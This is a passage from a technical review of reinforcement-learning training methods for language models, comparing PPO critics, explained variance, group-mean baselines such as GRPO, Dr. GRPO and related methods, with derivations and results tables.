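|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The policy improved much less. GenAC averaged 51.9% across six maths benchmarks in a single run, while GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs and VC-PPO, the repaired PPO with a pretrained one-pass critic, averaged 50.9%. GenAC's lead over the best VC-PPO run was 0.7 points. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration. All these runs used λ = 1, which left no bootstrapping bias for a more accurate critic to remove, and this may partly explain the modest gain.

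Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, train several small critics on separate sets of prompts. Their method, AsyPPO, ignores the advantages in states where the critics agree, on the grounds that the policy has little left to learn there, and excludes states where they disagree strongly from the bonus for varied behaviour. AsyPPO beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. These gains combine the effects of using small critics and using their disagreement, so they don't show how accurate the critics were.

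### Predictions that barely change as the answer unfolds

In *Hista and Numca* (ICML 2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark for value estimates. They trained PPO critics on answers from a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on about 5,000 partial answers to maths problems, using 20 continuations of each as the reference. The critic trained with λ = 1 had an average absolute error of 0.161 on unseen data, compared with 0.164 from giving every partial answer the average reward of 40 attempts at the same problem. Even after training on the test data, the critic had an error of 0.152.

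The critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group average. For the maths problem with a 30% success rate, such a critic would predict about 0.3 both before the solution begins and after an arithmetic error that ruins the answer. Every token would then get nearly the same weight, as in GRPO, but with the extra work of training a critic.

The training targets probably encourage this. With λ = 1, the target at every position in an answer is the final grade. The problem's difficulty is a good predictor of that grade, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most single steps hardly change the chance of success. A critic can therefore remove much of its training error just by learning which problems are hard.

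The collapse was not complete. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, critics that had trained on the test data had errors 8% to 10% lower than the group average in all five fields:

| Field | Average of 40 attempts | PPO critic | Hista | Two fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with many numbers | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| General maths | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
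| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

In every field, the critic was less accurate than an estimate from two continuations of the partial answer. Some of the measured error comes from the reference, which is the average of 20 continuations. When the true chance of success is one half, that average is typically off by about 0.09, so even a perfect critic would have shown some error.

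Chen and colleagues' method, Hista, needs no critic. It finds partial answers to the same problem that produce similar internal states in the policy network, then averages their final rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised average maths scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly worse with it.

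In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's predictions rise and fall with the actual chance of success. They estimated that chance at nine points along each answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point. Between neighbouring points, the PPO critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than random guessing. In one answer, a false claim lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

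Their alternative has the critic predict changes and add them up. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of text multiplies the odds of success by a ratio: how likely that text is in answers that turn out right, divided by how likely it is in answers that turn out wrong. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 and the next step is twice as likely in right answers. The odds double from 0.43 to 0.86, and the chance rises to 0.46. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the critic can use

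V̂(sₜ) = σ(f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ))

where f is the network's output at each position and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the sum into a probability.

With a frozen policy, this raised the accuracy of the direction from 50.7% to 52.7%. In full training, TPPO's average maths score was 7.0 points higher than PPO's with a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. PPO was a weak comparison because it scored below GRPO, but TPPO also beat GRPO, by 6.2 and 7.4 points respectively.

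These are large gains for a critic that still gets the direction wrong almost half the time. Part of the improvement may come from the new loss and from σ, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic with both changes also beat PPO, though by less than TPPO did.

### Testing a critic during training

Sampling continuations takes too much computation to do at every update, so many developers track explained variance instead. They can calculate it from numbers that training already produces:

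EV = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

*EVPO* derives what the sign of this number means when λ = 1. Let S be the variance of the true values across states, E the variance of the critic's errors, and N the remaining variance in returns, which comes from chance in how each answer continues. If the critic's errors are unrelated to that chance, Var(G − V̂) is E + N and Var(G) is S + N, so

EV = (S − E) / (S + N)

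When explained variance (EV) is below zero, the critic's errors vary more than the true values do, so subtracting the average reward would give less noisy advantages than subtracting the critic's prediction. The reverse is true when EV is above zero.

The EVPO method applies this rule separately to each group of attempts at a prompt. It uses the critic as the baseline if the group's EV is positive, and the group average otherwise. When S, E and N are known exactly, the rule always picks the baseline that gives less noisy advantages, but an EV calculated from a small group can have the wrong sign. Less noise also doesn't guarantee a better final policy, as the bandit experiments showed.

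The EVPO paper tested whether a bad critic causes bad training by adding random noise to the predictions of an already trained critic in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid. Performance fell as the noise increased and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10. If returns lie between 0 and 1, that much noise lowers EV to about −400 or below. The experiment therefore shows that a bad critic can ruin training, but not that the harm starts when EV reaches zero.

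A separate test supports the zero boundary more directly. The researchers tried EV thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 for switching baselines, and zero worked best. With a higher threshold, the method used the critic too rarely and training collapsed late, while a lower one made it rely on the critic too early and learn slowly.

The full comparison used two grid puzzles, an online shopping task and competition maths. StarPO-S is another method with a critic, and DAPO is another without one.

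| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The critic-based methods did much better than GRPO and DAPO on the three interactive tasks, but not on maths. EVPO scored highest on all four tasks. Each score is the best result during training, measured on 32 problems with 16 attempts each. EVPO's lead of about three points on maths could therefore be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain its 15-point lead on Sokoban.

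Explained variance (EV) can't detect a constant error, because adding the same number to every prediction shifts G − V̂ by a constant and leaves its variance unchanged. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give an EV of 0.64, and so do predictions of 1.2 and 0.4, which are both 0.3 too high.

Comparing the average prediction with the average return would reveal this error, and so would replacing Var(G − V̂) in the formula with the mean squared error, which lowers the second critic's result to 0.28. A constant error changes how strongly training reinforces whatever the policy sampled, and when λ is below 1 it can also bias training towards longer or shorter answers.

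In the same example, a critic that only separates hard problems from easy ones has an EV of 0.64, so a critic can have a high EV without judging individual steps. The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested had an EV between 0.7 and 0.9 but ranked next steps little better than chance. EVPO avoids this problem by comparing only attempts at the same prompt, but its test would still not detect a critic whose predictions are too high for every attempt at one prompt and too low for every attempt at another.

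### BPCO, one change at a time

Qi and colleagues treated unstable critics as a problem with the training recipe. They started from ordinary PPO, made one change at a time, and called the result Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that the model could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100%, so a failure would point to a fault in the training. They also tracked the model's score on AIME 2025 to see whether its learning generalised.

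Ordinary PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. Qi and colleagues replaced PPO's limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities with a limit on the difference between them. Under a ratio limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 only to 0.0012, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A limit on the difference allows the same absolute change in both cases. Training was then stable at λ = 1 but failed again at λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors enter the policy's update. They kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test for their next changes.

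Next, they bounded the critic's predictions. A standard critic can output any number, and theirs often predicted values below 0 or above 1 for a pass/fail reward. The bounded version is

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

where z is the network's raw output. This always lies between 0 and 1, and a simple rescaling fits it to other reward ranges. With this change, the model's reward on the training problems approached 1.

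They then trained the critic on the observed final reward, as in VC-PPO, and the policy's rewards became more stable and rose faster. They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. As a policy gets better at solving its problems, the true advantages shrink towards zero and the updates should shrink with them, but rescaling enlarges the remaining noise. Using the raw advantages made little difference to the training reward but improved the AIME score.

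Another change was to give the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. This doesn't change the true value of a partial solution, because the problem determines the answer, but the critic no longer has to work out the answer before judging whether a solution is heading towards it. Training became faster and explained variance rose. The AIME score also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. By the end of its 1,500 iterations, a run had made more than 1,000 attempts per problem, so a method that learned faster also had more time to overfit.

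The last change removed the reference answer again and set the policy's λ from the response length, using the formula from VAPO. With λ fixed at 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score then fell. Setting λ to 1 avoided the fall but slowed learning. The best compromise was to set α, the constant in VAPO's formula, to 0.4. This gives the final grade a weight of about 8% at the first token, compared with almost none at VAPO's setting.

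### BPCO against a group of 16

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt and BPCO sampled one. Both used the same number of responses per iteration, so BPCO used 16 times as many prompts. A second comparison method used a critic with length-adapted λ and observed-reward targets, but it didn't bound the critic's predictions and it still rescaled advantages. All the methods used the new limit on probability changes.

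On about 40,000 maths problems, BPCO did better than both Dr. GRPO and the other critic method with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, BPCO again beat Dr. GRPO, while the other critic method stopped improving on AIME after about 100 steps. With the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, BPCO and Dr. GRPO performed about equally well. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

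Shan and colleagues estimate that a PPO iteration with a critic as large as the policy takes 1.8 times as much computation as a GRPO iteration with the same number of responses. BPCO also requires a known reward range.

With the larger set of problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up training and raised AIME scores. Showing it official solutions also helped a little, although only 18% of the problems had one. *Le Critique* (2026) found that critics given hidden information had higher explained variance in every environment it tested, and that the policy tended to improve most where explained variance rose most. But in BPCO's rubric task, showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance without improving the policy.

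### Architecture or training recipe?

Shan and colleagues conclude that architecture limits one-pass critics, and that scaling alone can't remove the limit. Qi and colleagues, whose critics still predict in one pass, conclude that the critic is "not an inherent weakness" if its outputs, targets, inputs and effect on the policy fit together.

In *Start Classifying*, switching the critic to classification, with nothing else changed, brought consistent gains in maths, tool use and search, which supports the case for a better training recipe. But recipes don't always transfer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the VAPO recipe scored 2.6 points below ordinary PPO with the 4-billion-parameter model and about the same with the 8-billion one.

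The two groups also measured different things. Shan and colleagues compared predictions with the results of fresh continuations and found one-pass critics weak at ranking next steps. Qi and colleagues measured explained variance and the policy's scores, so their critics might be stable and useful while ranking steps badly. Shan and colleagues' one-pass critics used the standard unbounded output and were not given a reference answer, and their VC-PPO runs rescaled the advantages. Their comparison therefore left out the changes that Qi and colleagues found most useful.

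A poor training recipe explains the training collapses better than an architectural limit does, since Qi and colleagues stopped them without changing how the critic computes its predictions. An architectural limit better explains why the error stayed flat across model sizes, but a poor recipe shared by all the critics could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with bounded predictions and reference answers would help separate the two explanations. If the error still did not fall with size, the case for an architectural limit would be much stronger.

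## Does a group average avoid the critic's bias?

A group average avoids both of the critic errors that can mislead a policy, because it uses no trained network and never replaces an observed reward with a prediction. But each response's own reward is included in its baseline, so the cancellation proof does not directly apply. Including it has the same effect as slightly reducing the step size. How a trainer handles groups in which every response gets the same grade can matter more.

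### Counting a response in its own baseline

Suppose response i in a group of G responses earns the reward rᵢ. The group-mean baseline m averages all G rewards, while the leave-one-out baseline b₋ᵢ averages only the other G − 1. The responses are separate samples from the policy, so b₋ᵢ does not depend on response i, and its errors cancel on average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) credits the leave-one-out method to Kool and colleagues (2019) and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024).

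The group mean is a mixture of the response's own reward and the leave-one-out baseline:

m = rᵢ/G + (1 − 1/G) · b₋ᵢ

Subtracting this from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − m = (1 − 1/G) · (rᵢ − b₋ᵢ)

The group mean therefore gives every response (1 − 1/G) times its leave-one-out advantage. Since the leave-one-out gradient is correct on average, the group-mean gradient is on average (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, or 7/8 of it for a group of eight. For example, if two of eight responses are right, the group mean gives each right response an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, while leave-one-out gives them 0.857 and −0.286.

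The factor depends only on the size of the group, so it shrinks the gradient equally for easy and hard prompts and leaves its direction unchanged. With plain gradient steps, multiplying the learning rate by 8/7 would undo the shrinkage. Adam largely cancels constant factors in the gradient.

Bereket and Leskovec compared the group-mean and leave-one-out baselines with groups of only four, where the factor is 3/4. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the probability that disturbing one gene would strongly affect the activity of others in a cell. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.036 with the group mean and 0.040 with leave-one-out, and both models were 68% accurate. Unlike standard GRPO, neither version divided by the spread of rewards.

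### Why mixed groups look biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, appear to contradict this. Their main theorem covers pass/fail rewards in mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong response. In these groups, the baseline is too high on average for prompts the model solves less than half the time, and too low for prompts it solves more than half the time.

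The reason is simple. A mixed group of eight has at least one right response, so its average is at least 0.125. If the model's true success rate on the prompt is 0.1, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. For a success rate of p, the average baseline in mixed groups is

(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G)

The denominator is the probability that a group is mixed. With p = 0.1 and G = 8, that probability is 0.57 and the average baseline is 0.176. With p = 0.9, the average baseline is 0.824.

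A right response to the harder prompt has a true advantage of 0.9, but in mixed groups it gets only 0.79 on average. Yang and colleagues argue that such errors make the policy learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. The numbers are correct, but they don't support that conclusion, as the average advantages for groups of eight show:

| Success rate | Response | True advantage | Mixed groups only | All groups |
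|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Right | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| 0.1 | Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | −0.500 | −0.441 | −0.438 |
| 0.9 | Right | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | −0.900 | −0.788 | −0.788 |

Every number in the last column is 7/8 of the true advantage. The factor (1 − 1/G) explains the drop from 0.9 to 0.79. Selecting mixed groups has almost no effect here, because at a success rate of 0.1 a correct response is almost never in a uniform group. The other seven responses would all have to be correct too.

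About 48% of wrong responses to the same prompt land in uniform groups, where each gets an advantage of zero. Including them changes the average advantage for wrong responses from −0.168 in mixed groups alone to −0.088 across all groups. These zeros don't change the policy's total update, so the average gradient is still 7/8 of the true one at every level of difficulty. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the group baseline is unbiased when all groups are counted.

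They also looked for the error in practice. From each of two maths datasets, they took 50 prompts with exactly one right response in eight and 50 with exactly one wrong response, then sampled 128 responses to each. For the first kind of prompt, fewer than 16 right responses out of 128 would suggest that the baseline had been too high. This happened for 24 of the 50 prompts in one dataset and 15 in the other. For prompts with one wrong response, the predicted error was a baseline that was too low, which appeared in 12 and 21 cases. The average of eight responses was therefore wrong in the predicted direction for many prompts, but for fewer than half in each of the four sets.

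### Replacing the groups that teach nothing

Groups whose responses all get the same reward waste computation because their advantages are all zero. At a success rate of 0.1, all eight responses fail in 43% of groups. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes as continuing to generate responses until some advantages are not zero. Dropping groups with identical rewards doesn't change the direction of the update, but replacing them can change how much each prompt contributes to it.

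Suppose the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. The average gradient from that group is

(1 − 1/G) · (true gradient) / (probability of a mixed group)

The direction is still correct for each prompt, but prompts that rarely produce mixed groups get extra weight:

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | × 12.9 |
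| 0.1 | 57.0% | × 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | × 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | × 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | × 1.76 |

This can greatly change how much each prompt affects training. In the two-response problem, the true gradient on the logit is p(1 − p), so a prompt with a 50% success rate normally has about 25 times the effect of one with a 1% success rate. Repeatedly sampling the same prompt reduces that ratio to about two. Selecting mixed groups this way makes the policy learn more from very hard prompts, which is the opposite of the problem that Yang and colleagues describe.

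The extra weight cancels if the trainer instead fills the gaps with groups from other randomly chosen prompts. A prompt with a 10% success rate still has 1.76 times the usual gradient in each mixed group, but only 57% of its groups enter the batch, and the two factors multiply to 1. The batch contains more useful groups, and the gain is proportionally the same for every prompt.

### What explains the gains from the correction?

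Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate, C, of the model's success rate across batches, and multiplies each advantage by

λ_scale · exp(±|m − C|)

where λ_scale is a constant, unrelated to the λ in GAE. The sign is positive for right responses in groups that did worse than C, and for wrong responses in groups that did better. It is negative for the rest.

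Suppose C is 0.5, λ_scale is 1, and one response in eight is right. If we ignore GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, HA-DW raises the right response's advantage from 0.875 to 1.27 and shrinks each wrong response's from −0.125 to −0.086. Multiplying every advantage by 8/7 would be enough to undo the factor of 7/8. HA-DW does much more than that, because it gives extra weight to whichever result is rare in the group.

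HA-DW raised average scores by 0.9 to 2.9 points in maths and by 1.6 to 3.4 points in code across three models and three group-based algorithms. Five repeated runs of GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points on each of five maths benchmarks, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But according to the published settings, filtering was off in every run, including those with DAPO. The trainer was not replacing uniform groups, so there was no distortion from resampling for HA-DW to correct.

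Other tests on the same Qwen model help to show where the gain came from:

| Method | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 46.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 47.0 |
| HA-DW with λ_scale = 1 | 47.4 |
| HA-DW with C fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | 47.8 to 48.1 |
| HA-DW on hard prompts only | 48.2 |
| Full HA-DW, λ_scale = 1.3 | 48.7 |

At a success rate of 0.1, doubling the group size cuts the average baseline error in mixed groups from 0.076 to 0.023. If this error were limiting GRPO's performance, groups of 16 should have produced much of HA-DW's gain, but they added only half a point.

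More than half of the 2.2-point gain depended on raising λ_scale from 1 to 1.3. This multiplies every advantage by the same number, so it can't correct an error that has opposite signs on easy and hard prompts. Adam should also cancel most of the effect of this scaling, which makes the improvement hard to explain. Running plain GRPO with every advantage multiplied by 1.3 would be a useful control.

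The rest of the gain probably comes from giving more weight to rare successes. On the MATH500 benchmark, HA-DW improved results on the hardest problems by 3.4 points and made little difference on the others. It also led to somewhat longer responses. When Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of training tokens, HA-DW's average lead shrank to 1.5 points. If grading is unreliable, extra weight on rare successes also amplifies wrong answers that the grader accepts. When the researchers flipped the grades on some hard prompts, HA-DW led GRPO by only 0.6 points.

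### Failed responses with positive advantages

Partial credit lets a wrong response score above its group's average, which can't happen with pass/fail grading. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoRPO* that GRPO then reinforces the wrong response. They trained a model to rate two candidate solutions, one of them correct. The reward was 1 for strongly preferring the correct solution, 0.5 for weakly preferring it, −1 for a tie or for weakly preferring the wrong one, and −2 for strongly preferring the wrong one.

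In one example, a response gave a weak preference for the wrong solution and earned −1. The group's average was −1.125, so the failed response received an advantage of +0.125. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with positive advantages.

Their alternative, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), never lets the baseline fall below a threshold for acceptable answers:

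b = max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the response in the example gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group's average rises above the threshold, CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO, so it still scores good responses relative to one another.

A failed response can get a positive advantage without biasing the average gradient. Training maximises reward, so moving from −2 to −1 is an improvement, and Garg, Zhang and colleagues accept that the group mean is unbiased in expectation. CoRPO also changes the average gradient very little. In a group of G responses, changing one response's reward moves the clipped baseline by at most 1/G of that change. In groups of eight, a difference between two rewards therefore keeps at least 7/8 of its size before any rescaling.

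Single updates do change, and this can matter because reinforcing a mediocre action that beats a low baseline can trap the policy, as in the bandit experiments. CoRPO's higher baseline mostly discourages sampled responses early in training, when only about 30% of responses use the group mean. That share later rises to about 80%. If the rewards rank failures badly, the threshold also prevents training from reinforcing a failure only because it scored higher than another failure.

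The results show a trade-off. Average accuracy over 16 attempts was:

| Training task | Test task | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging code | Judging code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Judging code | Judging maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Judging maths | Judging maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Judging maths | Judging code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Models trained with CoRPO did slightly worse on the task they were trained on and slightly better on the other one. Garg, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting. But the models trained on maths gained only 0.2 points on code, so the evidence for better generalisation comes mainly from the models trained on code.

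### Baselines from earlier attempts

A baseline computed from past attempts can give a useful signal even when every current response gets the same grade. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO) stores an estimated success rate for each prompt and samples one response at a time. It calculates the advantage before adding the new reward to the estimate, so the response does not affect its own baseline and the factor (1 − 1/G) disappears.

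The stored estimate can go out of date. Suppose the model's success rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 but the estimate is still 0.3. Successes then get +0.7 instead of +0.4, and failures get −0.3 instead of −0.6. A baseline that is too low makes training reinforce sampled responses too strongly, even though the average gradient is still correct for on-policy data.

SPO therefore discounts old results more heavily when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at the prompt. If an estimate of 0.3 has the weight of eight past attempts, one new success raises it to 0.38. If the policy has changed enough to halve that weight, the same success raises it to 0.44. SPO also subtracts the average advantage across the batch, which removes any error that all prompts share.

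With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, SPO scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO on average across five maths benchmarks. But SPO also samples prompts with intermediate success rates more often and rescales advantages across the whole batch, so its baseline may account for only part of the gain.

Group averages can involve stale data too. In the *Li²SAO* (2026) experiments, the trainer couldn't use a finished response until the other seven in its group were complete, and it kept updating the policy in the meantime. The group's average then described an older policy, and the responses were partly off-policy, which lets baseline errors affect the average gradient. The method later switches from groups to single responses, and the delay, measured in policy updates, fell sharply after the switch.

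Storing a separate estimate for each prompt works poorly if the model rarely sees the same prompt twice. *BV-Blend* avoids this by mixing the current group's average with the past average for a cluster of similar prompts:

b = w · (past average) + (1 − w) · (group average)

The weight w is larger when the past rewards vary little and come from many responses. With a past average of 0.3 and a w of 0.5, the baseline is 0.15 if all eight current responses fail. Every response then gets a negative advantage, whereas GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

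With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BV-Blend raised the average maths score from 45.5 to 51.7. Setting w to 0.5 for every prompt gave 43.7, so the choice of weight matters a great deal. All these versions also mixed past and current measures of reward spread and divided by the result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

BV-Blend limits staleness by giving the newest batch 90% of the weight in its stored averages. But it updates a cluster's average only when a prompt from that cluster appears, and w does not fall as the average gets older. If all the recent responses in a cluster failed, their rewards hardly vary, so w is close to 1. The method then relies almost entirely on those failures, even if the policy has since learned to solve the cluster's prompts.

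## What does dividing by the spread of rewards do to learning?

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike the subtraction, the division changes how much each prompt counts, and when outcomes are random it can train the model to favor a wrong answer over the right one.

### Which rewards set the scale

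Dividing by the spread of rewards makes the size of an update independent of the reward's units. Algorithms differ in which rewards they use to measure the spread.

Some methods keep a running scale throughout training. PopArt, published in 2016, tracked the average and spread of the returns a critic had to predict. Whenever these changed, it adjusted the critic's last layer so that its predictions stayed the same in the original units. A 2019 version kept separate statistics for each task. Decugis and colleagues describe this as a way to stop tasks with large rewards from dominating the shared gradient. Pass/fail grading removes much of this problem, since every task's reward is already 0 or 1.

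Other algorithms divide by the spread across the current batch. This scales all the batch's advantages by the same factor, so it mainly changes the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that small minibatches give noisy estimates of the spread. *REINFORCE++* (2025) uses the whole batch, for example 1,024 responses to 256 prompts.

GRPO measures the spread of rewards within the group of responses to one prompt. This spread differs between prompts, so dividing by it changes the prompts' relative weights.

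### What training maximises after the division

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and the reward is 1 or 0. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), so in a large group the spread is close to √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average gradient for this problem is ∇p, because p is the expected reward. With it, the average gradient is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 · arcsin(√p)]

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p), which simplifies to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Over many problems, training therefore maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and extend it to groups of limited size.

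The table gives the weight on ∇p, which would be 1 without the division, and the resulting gradient on the logit in the two-response problem:

| Success rate p | Weight, large groups | Weight, groups of eight | Logit gradient without division | Logit gradient with division, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

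In large groups, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% counts for 1.9 times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. The effect is weaker in groups of eight because a problem with a 5% success rate often produces eight failures and no update. As the success rate approaches zero, the weight on improving it levels off at √(G − 1) for groups of size G, or about 2.6 for groups of eight.

Verma's claim that the formula "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided" is true of single responses but not of whole groups. If seven of eight responses are right, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets 0.38. The absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 in an evenly split group.

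Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are divided by their spread, σ, a group's update is exactly σ times the difference between the average gradients of its right and wrong responses. Without the division, the multiplier is σ², so an evenly split group's multiplier is 2.3 times that of a group split seven to one. With the division, it is 1.5 times. The division therefore narrows the gap, but evenly split groups still get the larger multiplier.

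To estimate the effect on real data, they used 215,608 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

For any single problem, 2 · arcsin(√p) rises whenever p does, so the division doesn't change which answer is best. It matters only when improving the model on one problem makes it worse on another or uses up limited training.

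### The case for Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called this weighting a question-level difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and removed the division in their method, Dr. GRPO. They argued that the gradient of expected reward contains no such term, so an algorithm that includes it maximises something other than expected reward.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. Under standard GRPO, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Because the penalty per token is weaker for long answers, training favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Liu and colleagues found the same length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

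They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had stopped improving much. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and the model reasoned about equally well. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the spread of rewards. The length division is the more likely cause of the extra length, so the result is weak evidence against dividing by the spread.

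### Forecasts of random outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec found a much clearer harm. In their task, a model reads a question about a random event and states the probability that it will happen. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

Their simplest test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The "language model" was a table that chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category. With standard GRPO, it learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 0.239. The gap was 0.002 with GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards, 0.002 with the leave-one-out baseline, and 0.005 with PPO.

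A small example shows why. Suppose the true probability is 70%, half the responses in a group forecast 70%, and the other half forecast 80%:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 80% minus reward for 70% | +0.134 | −0.405 | −0.028 |
| Advantage of forecasting 80%, after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The raw rewards favour the correct forecast because an overconfident forecast loses more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when the event happens. The spread of rewards is also larger when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it cancels the extra loss. The result depends only on which forecast was closer to the outcome, and 80% is closer seven times out of ten. Once the model has moved to 80%, the same calculation favours 90% over 80%, and so on up to the highest forecast available.

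The same problem appeared in a language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The GRPO result comes from the same training step as the other methods' results, although GRPO's reward on validation data had started falling early, so stopping sooner would probably have given a smaller gap. Accuracy was nearly the same for all methods because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

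Neither PPO's limit on update size nor reusing data for several updates made a difference. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages for a reward based on squared error and saw the same bias towards extreme forecasts. In the two-forecast example, any reward that increases as the forecast gets closer to the outcome gives the same result.

The problem arises because all the responses in a group share one random outcome, and dividing by the group's spread of rewards gives different outcomes different weights. It can't arise with a maths problem, which has a fixed answer. Dividing by the spread of rewards across a large batch should also avoid most of the harm, because both outcomes would then get nearly the same divisor.

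### Lone successes and lucky guesses

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, object to the weight that dividing by the spread gives to rare successes. With pass/fail rewards, a success gets an advantage of √(failures / successes). In a group of 16 responses, a lone success gets √15, or 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5, so the division raises the ratio between them from about 1.9 to 3.9.

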